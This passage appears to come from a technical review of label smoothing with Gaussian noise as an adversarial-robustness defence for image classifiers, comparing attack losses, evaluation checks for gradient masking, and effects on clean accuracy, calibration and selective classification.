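Heavy smoothing makes the second- and third-highest logits, h₂ and h₃, nearly equal, so the DLR loss puts almost no weight on the true class's logit. The attack therefore starts by raising h₂ relative to h₃, whereas the margin loss also pushes down the true class's logit. If accuracy falls sharply after switching from the DLR loss to the margin loss, the DLR loss was at fault. However, on the networks that Croce and Hein tested, the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than the DLR loss did, and never more than five points lower.

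### Other classes, starting points and sources

Next, the tester runs the attack once for each wrong class. The targeted form of the DLR, for a chosen class c, is

−(z(t) − z(c)) / (h₁ − (h₃ + h₄)/2).

If accuracy drops much further under the targeted attack than under the untargeted one, the untargeted attack had been pushing inputs towards a poorly chosen class. Croce and Hein measured such a drop on a network trained with adversarial interpolation, which combines adversarial examples with smoothed labels. Its accuracy fell from 49.40% under the untargeted DLR loss to 37.54% under the targeted version, while that of a standard adversarially trained network fell only from 46.03% to 44.28%.

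Choosing the target class is not enough if the attack's steps are too small. Ma and colleagues attacked the same interpolation defence with MultiTargeted, using the plain margin loss and steps of 0.8/255, and measured 66.30% accuracy. The targeted DLR loss with APGD's adjustable steps reduced accuracy to 37.53%.

The fifth test repeats the attack from starting points chosen to produce different outputs, as in ODI, or from a misclassified image outside the budget. If the attack succeeds from some starting points and fails from others, the gradients near the original image were misdirecting it. More random starts are a poor substitute, and so is momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. On three of the four defences that Ma and colleagues examined closely, an attack with momentum did worse than ordinary PGD.

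A gradient-free attack comes sixth. It can reveal that a local gradient points the wrong way, as SPSA did for Summers and Dinneen. But SPSA still estimates the slope of a loss, and that loss may be misleading. Against the interpolation defence, SPSA succeeded on 24.8% of images with its usual objective and 40.3% with the two-stage objective of Margin Decomposition. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that improve its objective, so it doesn't need to estimate a slope.

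Transfer attacks come last because they require training other networks. An ordinary network seems to be the best source of adversarial examples for attacking a smoothed one. In Summers and Dinneen's tests, examples from an adversarially trained source left the smoothed network with 75.6% accuracy, nine points more than examples from an ordinary source. The tester should also try the examples on a second ordinary network. If that network classifies many of them correctly, the attack is too weak to show anything about the smoothed one.

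### Two checks that are too weak

Many papers clear their own defences with a list of warning signs from Athalye and colleagues:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
3. An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds on fewer than 100% of images.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

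Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs may not cover every case of masking. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) checked its method against the list and found none of the five signs. Accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 43.65% at a budget of 8/255 to 10.70% at 16/255 and zero at 255/255. The paper concluded that its method does not cause obfuscated gradients. The defence may well be sound, but passing these checks can't prove it.

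The unlimited-budget check is especially easy to pass. At 255/255, the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so any classifier's accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is broken. Mahmood and colleagues found the rounding fault in their ballot-reading networks this way. But reaching zero shows only that the attack works with no limit on the perturbation. Many attacks also set the step size as a fraction of the budget. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 255/255 increases a step of ε/10 from 0.8/255 to 25.5/255, which is large enough to jump over the misleading region around the image that stops the attack at the normal budget.

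Ma and colleagues showed how much these checks can miss. They applied all five to four defences and found no clear sign of masking. PGD with an unlimited budget succeeded on every image. But at 8/255, ordinary PGD left the four networks with 60–72% accuracy, and Margin Decomposition reduced this to 39–45%.

Some evaluations instead plot the loss around an image along one or two random directions and take a smooth surface as evidence that the gradients are reliable. But random directions can miss the changes an attacker would make in an image with 3,072 pixel values. Suppose the logit gap depends linearly on the pixel values, with slopes of equal size. An attacker who moves every value the right way gets 3,072 times the effect of moving one. With random signs, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically only √3,072, or about 55, times the effect of moving one. A random change of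 8/255 per pixel value therefore has about as much effect as a well-aimed change of 0.14/255, so even an undefended network can look smooth and safe on such a plot.

Random sampling has the same limitation. For each defence, Ma and colleagues took 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, tried 100,000 random points around each, and found no adversarial examples. Yet for the interpolation defence, Margin Decomposition found adversarial examples for more than a third of the images that PGD had missed. A more informative plot would follow the line from the original image to an adversarial example found by another attack, because the loss must rise somewhere along it.

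### AutoAttack and attacks built for the defence

AutoAttack runs much of this testing order without any tuning. It starts with APGD on cross-entropy, then runs APGD on the targeted DLR loss and a targeted version of FAB, each against nine wrong classes, and ends with Square Attack, which uses 5,000 queries. The gradient-based attacks take 100 steps per run. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 networks from published defences that have no random components. The accuracy they measured was lower than reported for all but one network, and more than ten points lower for 13.

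AutoAttack's four attacks need to be run together. On the interpolation defence, APGD with cross-entropy alone left 71.40% accuracy, while all four left 36.45%. A smoothed network with many classes may also need more than nine targets. AutoAttack targets the incorrect classes with the highest logits, but heavy smoothing makes those logits nearly equal, so the choice of nine classes out of 99 could be almost arbitrary.

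Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a "minimal test". According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known accuracy, which allows for stronger results from other attacks. The difference is often small. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with their own versions, the results for 17 defences changed by at most 0.4 points.

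An adaptive evaluation goes further by using an attack designed around how a particular defence works. Athalye and colleagues did this for nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the adapted attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. For example, if a defence included a step with no usable derivative, the researchers replaced it with a similar differentiable function when computing gradients. Smoothing leaves the network fully differentiable, so an adaptive attack has to deal with misleading gradient directions instead, as Margin Decomposition and the surrogate attack of Naseer and colleagues do.

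Recent work has made the standard attacks faster and less prone to rounding errors. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues (2025) modified it for their two-class ballot networks, where it avoided the rounding that had zeroed the gradients. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) introduced a faster alternative to trying every class separately. The attack starts with cross-entropy, briefly pushes the image away from the class with the tenth-highest logit, and then switches to the untargeted DLR loss. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, it reduced accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds, while the class-by-class attack took 1,938 seconds to reach 67.29%.

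They tested only networks already trained to be robust, and none trained with label smoothing alone. Their method relies on the ranking of the wrong classes, which is least informative when smoothing is heavy. The separate runs are therefore probably still worth doing for heavily smoothed networks.

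## Adding Gaussian noise to the training images

Shafahi and colleagues claimed that label smoothing alone does not make a network more robust and can even make it less so. In their experiments, label smoothing became "shockingly effective" once they also added random noise to the training images. They added a random number to each pixel, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and left the smoothed label unchanged.

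### MNIST: neither ingredient works alone

The clearest evidence comes from MNIST networks with different amounts of label smoothing and noise. Shafahi and colleagues attacked each network with 40-step PGD from a random start, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 of the brightness range. Noise with σ = 0.3 typically changes a pixel by about as much as this limit.

| Noise σ | No smoothing | α = 0.2 | α = 0.75 | α = 0.95 |
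|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not reported | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.3 | 2.90% | 70.97% | 75.21% | 74.02% |
| 0.5 | 11.75% | 76.81% | 78.35% | 74.15% |
| 0.7 | 13.68% | 66.34% | 70.11% | not reported |

*Robust accuracy on MNIST under 40-step PGD with cross-entropy, after 400,000 training iterations.*

Networks trained with label smoothing but no noise had 0% accuracy under attack, and those trained with noise but no smoothing had less than 14%. Networks trained with both had 66–78%, and an attack using the margin loss gave similar figures for them.

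With noise added, heavy smoothing has little advantage over mild smoothing. At σ = 0.5, accuracy stayed between 74% and 79% from α = 0.2 to α = 0.95. Shafahi and colleagues write that larger smoothing factors give more robust networks, but these results don't show a consistent gain. The amount of noise matters more. With α = 0.2, accuracy was 15.59% at σ = 0.1 and 55.50% at σ = 0.2, peaked at about 77% for σ between 0.4 and 0.5, then declined.

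Longer training also helped. With α = 0.95 and σ = 0.3, accuracy rose from 60.70% after 100,000 iterations to 74.02% after 400,000 and 83.60% after 2 million. The last figure was the best result for any smoothed network on MNIST, but 9.6 points below the 93.20% of an adversarially trained network.

### How noise could flatten the logits

Shafahi and colleagues use their linear estimate of robustness, the logit gap divided by the gradient gap, to explain how noise and label smoothing interact. Noise alone mostly widened the logit gap and shrank the gradient gap only slightly. Smoothing alone shrank both gaps. Using both, at α = 0.75 and σ = 0.5, shrank the gradient gap much more than the logit gap. The gradients of individual logits became smaller, and those of different classes pointed in more similar directions. Both changes grew with α.

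They add noise because label smoothing controls the logits only at the training images, which fill a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values. Adversarial images lie just outside this region, and so do noisy copies of the training images. Training on the noisy copies should therefore keep the logits flat where an attacker searches.

The noisy copies are further from the original than the attacker can go, though in other directions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it a straight-line distance of 0.5 × √784, or 14, while an attacker with a budget of 0.3 per pixel can move it at most 8.4. But the effects of random changes mostly cancel, so for a linear logit gap with slopes of the same size for every pixel, the attacker's change has about 17 times the effect of the noise. Training therefore hardly ever includes an image as damaging as an adversarial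 one, so any protection has to come from smaller gradients.

Shafahi and colleagues don't derive why noise shrinks the gradients so much more when the labels are smoothed, but a standard approximation suggests a reason. For small noise and a network that is roughly linear around the image, the average loss over the noisy copies is

loss(x) + (σ²/2) Σ p(k) p(l) ‖∇z(k) − ∇z(l)‖², summed over all pairs of classes k and l.

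The added term penalises the sum of squared differences between each pair of classes' gradients, weighted by the product of the two classes' probabilities. With one-hot labels, training can make this weight almost vanish by widening the logit gap. At a gap of 15, the weight for the true class and a wrong class is about 0.0000003. With labels smoothed to α = 0.9, it stays near 0.19 × 0.09, or 0.017. Even if the unsmoothed network's gradients grew in proportion to the gap, which would make them about 20 times larger, its penalty would be more than a hundred times weaker.

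This fits the finding that noise alone mainly widened the logit gap. It also suggests why the exact value of α made little difference on MNIST, since any substantial smoothing keeps the gap finite and stops the penalty from fading. The approximation is rough at σ = 0.5, where the noise is large.

Shafahi and colleagues also found that, on MNIST, adversarial training and label smoothing with Gaussian noise each left roughly 400 of the 1,024 neurons in the penultimate layer inactive on all test images. This similarity is weak evidence of robustness, because two networks can use a similar number of features and still differ in how easily an attacker can change those features.

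### CIFAR-10: the result depends on the attack's loss

For CIFAR-10, they trained a WideResNet-28-10 and used a budget of 8/255. The noise is now measured on the scale from 0 to 255, so σ = 20 is two and a half times the budget. By their count, 640,000 iterations of this training take as long as the 80,000 iterations of adversarial training used for the comparison network. Most of their runs therefore took much less time than the adversarial training.

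| α | Noise σ | Iterations | FGSM | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 160,000 | 76.07% | 37.67% | 39.60% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 160,000 | 74.50% | 40.22% | 39.96% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 160,000 | 74.29% | 39.20% | 37.73% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 160,000 | 75.25% | 43.00% | 41.29% |
| 0.95 | 30 | 160,000 | 64.77% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 160,000 | 61.42% | 49.23% | 35.93% |
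| 0.95 | 40 | 320,000 | 55.11% | 46.82% | 19.27% |
| Adversarial training | none | 80,000 | 56.22% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

*Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 20-step PGD from a random start. The FGSM attack uses cross-entropy.*

The label-smoothed network with α = 0.95 and σ = 30 is eight points more accurate than the adversarially trained network under PGD with cross-entropy, but six points less accurate under the margin loss. An attacker can try both, so the label-smoothed network's robust accuracy is at most 40.68%. When each network is measured under the more damaging attack, none of the 15 label-smoothed networks in the full results matches the adversarially trained one. The best of them, with α = 0.8, σ = 30 and 320,000 iterations, kept 42.96% accuracy.

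The rows with σ = 30 and 160,000 iterations isolate the effect of heavy smoothing. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.95 added 16 points under the cross-entropy attack but only one under the margin-loss attack. Nearly all the apparent gain therefore comes from a weaker cross-entropy attack. The averaging over wrong classes described earlier could explain why that attack is weaker. At the decision boundary of a network that fits its labels, the nearest wrong class has 44% of the weight in the cross-entropy gradient when α = 0.2 and 13% when α = 0.95.

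With α = 0.95, the gap between the results for the two losses grew with the noise. It was under two points at σ = 20, about 13 points at σ = 30, and 27.55 points for the network with σ = 40 and 320,000 iterations. In that last case, the cross-entropy attack missed existing adversarial examples for at least 27.55% of the test images. For the adversarially trained network, the gap was about one point.

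The last smoothed network in the table is probably not typical. Its accuracy on the training images was 94.10%, compared with 98.94% after half as many iterations, so something seems to have gone wrong late in training. The difference at σ = 40 after 160,000 iterations is 13.30 points, almost the same as at σ = 30. The disagreement between the losses is well supported, but there is less evidence that it grows steadily with noise.

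Shafahi and colleagues conclude that less noise protects better against FGSM, while more noise extends the flat region and protects better against iterative attacks. The FGSM results support the first claim. For α = 0.95, more noise improves accuracy against iterative attacks only when they use the cross-entropy loss, and only up to σ = 30. With the margin loss, accuracy never rises with noise. But with α = 0.2 and 80,000 iterations, raising σ from 20 to 30 increased accuracy by about seven points against attacks using either loss.

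Close agreement between the losses wouldn't prove that a network is robust, either. The losses also agreed closely for the smoothed network of Fu and colleagues, but starting the attack from better points reduced its accuracy almost to zero.

### Smoothing alone: 0% on MNIST and 75% on CIFAR-10

The 0.00% on MNIST seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 studies, in which smoothing without noise worked well against short attacks. Summers and Dinneen measured 41.7% accuracy under 10-step PGD, and Fu and colleagues measured 74.83% under 20-step PGD.

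The two sides tested different things. Shafahi and colleagues' evidence that smoothing alone does nothing comes entirely from MNIST. They trained every CIFAR-10 network with noise plus either smoothing or logit squeezing (a direct penalty on large logits), so they did not test smoothing alone or noise alone on that dataset.

The dataset is only part of the explanation, because smoothing alone can also have a very large effect on MNIST if the attack is weak enough. Fu and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST and measured 99.03% accuracy under FGSM with smoothing and zero without it, though they don't state the perturbation budget. FGSM takes one step, while the attack that reduced the accuracy of Shafahi and colleagues' smoothed networks to zero took 40.

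Its budget was also more than nine times the usual one for CIFAR-10. If smoothing flattens the loss only close to the images, as Naseer and colleagues suggest, a larger budget makes it easier for the attack to leave the flat region. The SVHN result is consistent with this explanation, since smoothing failed there under an ordinary 20-step attack with a budget of 12/255.

On CIFAR-10, attacks that ran for many steps or started from a well-chosen point reduced the smoothed networks' accuracy to 7.2% and 0.15%. The studies therefore agree that smoothing alone gives little protection against a strong attack, though they differ in how strong an attack was needed to show this.

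Whether noise improves robustness beyond label smoothing alone on CIFAR-10 remains unclear. Under 20-step PGD with cross-entropy, networks trained with both smoothing and noise had accuracies between 31% and 54%. Without noise, Summers and Dinneen reported 34.4%, using steps of about a quarter of the perturbation budget, and Fu and colleagues reported 74.83%, using steps of a tenth. Depending on the baseline, noise either helped or made the attack more successful. Testing a network with the same architecture, smoothing and attack but no noise would have settled the question.

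### Black-box results

Shafahi and colleagues also tested their networks with transfer attacks. On MNIST, they made the adversarial examples on an ordinary network.

| Noise σ | No smoothing | α = 0.2 | α = 0.75 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not reported | 29.33% | 21.26% | 19.81% |
| 0.3 | 80.67% | 85.38% | 84.10% | 85.00% |
| 0.5 | 89.71% | 89.50% | 88.83% | 87.87% |

*Accuracy on MNIST under a PGD transfer attack, after 400,000 training iterations.*

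The noise contributed more to accuracy than the smoothing did. At σ = 0.5, the network without smoothing was the most accurate of the four, and at σ = 0.3, smoothing added at most five percentage points. Without noise, the smoothed networks did poorly, and more smoothing made them slightly worse. The adversarially trained network kept 96.81% accuracy.

A network trained with noise and no label smoothing kept 89.71% accuracy under the transfer attack but only 11.75% under the white-box attack. The noise seems to leave the network with weak points, but different ones from an ordinary network's, which is enough to stop an attacker who has no access to the network.

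On CIFAR-10, the network with α = 0.95 and σ = 20 kept 71.58% accuracy under 7-step PGD with cross-entropy and up to 73.16% under the other PGD versions. The figures for adversarial training, copied from Madry and colleagues' paper, were 63.39% and 64.38%. Smoothing with noise appears clearly better, and Shafahi and colleagues present it that way in their introduction.

The choice of source network undermines the comparison. These adversarial examples came from a publicly available adversarially trained network, and such examples transfer badly to networks trained in other ways. Summers and Dinneen found that an undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 75.1% accuracy on examples from an adversarially trained source, but only 26.8% on examples from another undefended network. Accuracy of 71–73% against this kind of source is therefore not evidence of a defence.

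An adversarially trained target is at a disadvantage against the same source, because the two networks resemble each other. In Summers and Dinneen's tests, such a target was 58.0% accurate on examples from an adversarially trained source and 69.8% accurate on examples from an ordinary one. An ordinary source would probably have been a harder test for a smoothed network, since one defeated Fu and colleagues' smoothed network, but Shafahi and colleagues did not report results with an ordinary source for CIFAR-10.

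The amount of smoothing again made almost no difference. With σ = 20, accuracy under the first of these attacks was 71.74% at α = 0.2, 71.17% at α = 0.5 and 71.58% at α = 0.95.

One network, trained with α = 0.9, σ = 30 and 80,000 iterations, had an accuracy of between 10.02% and 10.08% under all six black-box attacks, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. Comparable networks kept 67–72%. The same network classified 90.59% of unmodified test images correctly and kept about 33% under white-box PGD, not far below similar networks. But white-box FGSM, which left most of the others above 60%, reduced its accuracy to 2.04%.

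Shafahi and colleagues don't explain this. If the figures are right, the white-box PGD attack missed adversarial examples for at least 23% of the images. Six nearly identical results at chance level look more like a fault in the evaluation, such as an incorrectly loaded network that gave every image the same class. This is also the only network in their CIFAR-10 results with α = 0.9, the value Fu and colleagues chose, so the two studies can't be compared at that setting.

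### Stronger attacks on noise-trained networks

Shafahi and colleagues tested for gradient masking on CIFAR-10 with more steps, random restarts and an unlimited budget. They ran all of these tests on one network trained with logit squeezing plus noise, and none on a label-smoothed network. Nine restarts lowered the squeezed network's accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.86%, but going from 20 steps to 1,000 with the margin loss lowered it from 49.73% to 40.94%.

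The label-smoothed networks needed these checks at least as much. The squeezed network's accuracy differed by less than three points between the two losses before the longer attacks, while the difference was 13 points for the smoothed network with α = 0.95 and the same noise and training time.

In the reading notes *Adversarial Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Li (2020) lists the paper by Shafahi and colleagues as withdrawn from the ICLR 2019 conference and reports that reviewers had given evidence of possible gradient masking. Li thought the reviewers were unfair and overconfident, and complained that one had ignored the paper's main analysis. Shafahi and colleagues posted the paper publicly on 25 October 2019.

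The closest independent test came a year earlier, in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own networks with logit squeezing and Gaussian noise, then searched for the attack step size and number of steps that did the most damage. They repeated the strongest attack from many random starting points.

| Network | Default PGD | Larger and more steps | With many restarts |
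|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squeezing and noise | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing and noise | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

*Robust accuracy measured by Mosbach and colleagues on 1,000 test images. The budgets are 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10.*

On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 0.01. The stronger attack took 200 steps of about 0.2, two thirds of the maximum allowed perturbation, and started from 10,000 random points. On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack took 400 steps and started from 100 points. The squeezed CIFAR-10 network was 11 percentage points ahead of adversarial training under the default attack and five percentage points behind under the stronger one.

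Mosbach and colleagues used different networks from Shafahi and colleagues and did not smooth the labels, but the two groups' MNIST recipes were similar. Both used noise with σ = 0.5. Shafahi and colleagues' logit-squeezed network with the lightest penalty kept 72.44% accuracy under 40-step PGD, almost the same as the 70.6% that Mosbach and colleagues started from. Noise evidently did not stop a logit penalty from masking gradients.

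The heavily smoothed MNIST networks' accuracy of 74–84% was measured with the same kind of 40-step attack, so it may well fall just as far under a stronger attack. The nine restarts used on CIFAR-10 offer little reassurance, because Mosbach and colleagues found MNIST images for which very few of 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example.

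## The cost in clean accuracy and how to weigh it

On CIFAR-10, heavy label smoothing by itself lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, while adversarial training lowers it by more than eight. But most of smoothing's apparent robustness disappears under strong attacks. Smoothing also has drawbacks that clean accuracy doesn't measure. For example, heavy smoothing pushes the network's confidence far below its accuracy, and even mild smoothing makes it harder to pick out predictions that are likely to be wrong.

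### What smoothing alone costs

| Dataset | Study | One-hot labels | Smoothed labels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fu and colleagues | 99.73% | 99.11% | −0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fu and colleagues | 95.44% | 94.74% | −0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | Summers and Dinneen | 87.4% | 86.9% | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fu and colleagues | 81.10% | 80.50% | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | Summers and Dinneen | 59.1% | 55.0% | −4.1 |
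| SVHN | Summers and Dinneen | 96.7% | 97.0% | +0.3 |

*Clean accuracy with and without smoothing, with no noise or adversarial examples in training.*

Fu and colleagues' unsmoothed network misclassified 456 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the smoothed network 526, and the adversarially trained network 1,317. Two training runs can differ by half a percentage point in accuracy by chance, and neither study reports how much its results varied from run to run.

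Smoothing can also raise accuracy, even at large values of α. In *Training Deep Neural Networks with Virtual Smoothing Classes* (2025), Zhou, Wei and colleagues tried smoothing factors across the whole range, mostly in steps of 0.1. They trained two networks on each of four datasets: SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. In all eight cases, the best smoothed network beat the one trained on one-hot labels, by between 0.16 and 2.13 percentage points. For the larger network, a ResNeXt, the best α was 0.9 on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. If they picked each α by its test accuracy, some of the gain is luck, since the best of ten similar networks will usually beat a single other one. Still, these results suggest that heavy smoothing probably doesn't have to lower accuracy on CIFAR-100.

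The 4.1-point loss that Summers and Dinneen measured there probably reflects how poorly their network fitted the data. Their ResNet-18 reached only 59.1% accuracy with one-hot labels, while the ResNet-18 of Zhou and colleagues reached 75.43%. Zhou and colleagues found that larger networks usually did best with a larger α. On ImageNet, the best α was 0.05 for a ResNet-18, with a gain of 0.06 points, and 0.7 for a large transformer (T2T-ViT-24), with a gain of 0.77 points. Heavy smoothing weakens the training signal that corrects mistakes, which should matter most to a network that still makes many mistakes on its training images.

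They also suggest that simpler datasets often need a higher α for the same network. But their own best values on SVHN were 0.3 and 0.1, which suggests the opposite.

### What the noise costs

Adding Gaussian noise to the training images lowers clean accuracy much more than smoothing the labels does. Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show the two effects separately.

| Noise σ | α = 0.2, 80,000 iterations | α = 0.95, 160,000 iterations |
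|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.94% | 92.88% |
| 30 | 91.08% | 90.70% |
| 40 | 87.97% | 87.81% |

*Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with smoothing and noise. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.*

Doubling the noise σ from 20 to 40 lowered clean accuracy by about five points at either smoothing factor. Raising the smoothing factor α made almost no difference. With σ = 30 and 160,000 iterations, clean accuracy was between 90.58% and 90.83% at all four smoothing factors from 0.2 to 0.95. Shafahi and colleagues did not train a CIFAR-10 network without noise, so the accuracy lost to the first 20 units of noise is unknown.

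The adversarially trained network in the comparison, from Madry and colleagues, had a clean accuracy of 87.25%. With α = 0.95, smoothing plus noise had a clean accuracy 5.6 points higher at σ = 20 but only 0.6 points higher at σ = 40, where the main remaining advantage is shorter training time.

Noise reduced accuracy less on MNIST, where the digits are bold shapes on a plain background. Without smoothing, accuracy was 99.42% at σ = 0.3 and 98.17% at σ = 1, where the noise is as large as the full brightness range. Smoothing without noise gave 99.36% at α = 0.2 and 99.21% at α = 0.95.

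### Why accuracy survives

A classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, however small its lead. At α = 0.9 with ten classes, the correct class's target lead is only 0.75, but smoothing also draws the wrong-class logits together, so a small lead is enough to classify correctly.

The order of the classes survives even for ambiguous images. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, write the target that a network learns as

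(1 − α) × true class probabilities + α/K.

Suppose a blurred photograph has a 60% chance of showing a cat and a 40% chance of showing a dog. With ten classes and α = 0.9, the targets are 0.15 for "cat", 0.13 for "dog" and 0.09 for each of the other classes. "Cat" has the highest target for every α below 1, so a network that fitted these targets exactly would make the same predictions with any amount of smoothing below that limit.

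Smoothing is also gentler than random relabelling, although the two are equivalent on average. If an engineer replaced 90% of the labels with classes drawn at random from ten, about 81% of the training images would have a wrong label, and a large network could memorise those mistakes. A smoothed label gives the average directly, and the true class always has the largest share.

### Where it could fail

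The most obvious danger is setting α very close to 1, where separating the classes barely lowers the loss. Guo and colleagues saw test error rise rapidly as α approached 1. But Shafahi and colleagues report that training rarely broke down even at very large smoothing factors, and their networks still trained well at α = 0.95. The upper limit on α for ten classes therefore seems to be above 0.95, at least with their training settings.

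At the same α, more classes widen the target gap, so a large number of classes is less of a problem than it may appear. The good results at α = 0.9 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are consistent with this.

Random wrong labels in the training data should do little extra harm. Replacing a share η of the labels with random classes has the same average effect as raising the smoothing factor to 1 − (1 − α)(1 − η). With α = 0.9 and η = 0.2, the factor rises to 0.92 and the target gap falls from 0.75 to 0.63. Smoothing also weakens the influence of wrong and correct labels by the same factor. Xia and colleagues cite earlier work in which smoothing improved accuracy on noisy labels, but they don't say how heavy the smoothing was. Consistent mistakes do more harm. If most of the dogs in a dataset are labelled "cat", the network will learn to call them cats with or without smoothing.

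Low numerical precision could matter if the format has a fixed step size. An 8-bit format that covers the range of an unsmoothed network's logits, from −5 to 15, has steps of about 0.08, so a logit gap of 0.75 spans fewer than ten steps and close decisions could become ties. Fitting the format to the smoothed network's range removes the problem. Floating-point formats use smaller steps for smaller numbers. In the 16-bit bfloat16 format, the steps between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004, so the same gap spans about 190 steps. None of the main studies of heavy smoothing reports a test at reduced precision. The rounding failures that Mahmood and colleagues traced occurred in networks that, unlike heavily smoothed ones, had almost complete confidence in one class.

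### Confidence far below accuracy

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should correctly classify 80% of the images to which it gives a top probability of 0.8. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, testers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

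With ten classes and α = 0.9, a network that fits its labels gives the true class a probability of 0.19. The smoothed network of Fu and colleagues classifies almost 95% of test images correctly, but anyone who read 0.19 as a probability would expect it to be right on only 19% of them. Subtracting the target confidence from an accuracy of 95% predicts the calibration error, and this prediction can be compared with the errors that Zhou and colleagues measured for a ResNeXt-29 on CIFAR-10.

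| α | Target confidence | Predicted error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 4 points | 8.8 points |
| 0.3 | 73% | 22 points | 25.3 points |
| 0.5 | 55% | 40 points | 42.1 points |
| 0.7 | 37% | 58 points | 59.4 points |
| 0.9 | 19% | 76 points | 75.6 points |

*Expected calibration error on CIFAR-10. With one-hot labels, the measured error was 3.1 points.*

The close match at high α shows that nearly all of the error comes from the labels. On CIFAR-100, the measured error was 69.5 points at α = 0.9 and 9.4 points with one-hot labels.

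Mild smoothing has a better reputation because ordinary networks tend to be overconfident. Müller and colleagues found that α = 0.05 could calibrate a network about as well as a separate correction after training. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues also measured a lower calibration error with α = 0.05 than with one-hot labels, but Zhou and colleagues found that the error rose from 3.1 to 5.6 points. The results may differ because Guo's group trained for 800 epochs and Zhou's for 200, so Guo's network had more time to become overconfident without smoothing.

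The standard correction is temperature scaling. After training, the engineer divides every logit by a constant T before softmax and chooses T on images kept out of training. For a heavily smoothed network, T must be below 1, to widen the gaps. With ten equally likely classes, a confidence of 95% needs a logit gap of

ln(0.95 × 9/0.05) = 5.14.

The gap at α = 0.9 is 0.75, so T should be about 0.145, which makes every logit almost seven times larger without changing the predicted classes. Zhou and colleagues report that temperature scaling improves the calibration of smoothed networks, but stretching their probabilities to fill the range from 0 to 1 doesn't fix it.

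An attacker can also change the temperature. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) changed only the temperature of a trained film-review classifier, which left its clean accuracy at 88.96%. Pushing confidence close to 100% raised accuracy under one word-substitution attack from 20.42% to 59.29%, while pushing confidence down to 50%, the minimum for two classes, raised it only to 25.17%. Most of the gains disappeared when the attacker corrected the temperature, and Raina and colleagues recommend including this correction in every robustness test.

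For a heavily smoothed image classifier, adjusting the temperature T takes little compute but is unlikely to be enough. Setting T to 0.145 would raise the nearest wrong class's weight in the cross-entropy gradient at the decision boundary from 15% to 62%, so the other classes would influence the attack less. But temperature doesn't affect the margin loss, and a short attack with that loss already failed on most images.

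### Refusing uncertain inputs

Some systems pass an image to a person when the classifier is unsure. This depends on the network being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. A network that gave every image a confidence of 95% and was right 95% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help to choose which images to pass on.

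Xia and colleagues trained networks that differed only in the amount of smoothing, then accepted only the predictions with the highest top probability. On ImageNet, smoothing slightly improved accuracy when the network classified every image, but made the top probability less useful for deciding which predictions to reject. The smoothed networks had to reject almost every image to keep errors to at most 1% of accepted predictions.

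They made the test harder by mixing 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes, which the networks had not seen in training. They then looked at the most confident tenth of the predictions.

| α | Errors among accepted photographs | Errors among accepted sketches | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
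| 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 10.0% |

*Error rates when a network answers only the tenth of images on which it is most confident, from the counts of Xia and colleagues.*

Their explanation starts from the gradient that training applies to the largest logit. Compared with one-hot training, smoothing adds

α(1 − P) − α/K,

where P is the probability that the prediction is wrong. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive value pushes the logit down. With ten classes and α = 0.9, the added term is 0.81 for a prediction that is certainly right and −0.09 for one that is certainly wrong. Smoothing therefore holds back the network's correct answers much more than its mistakes, and some mistakes end up looking relatively confident. The effect is proportional to α.

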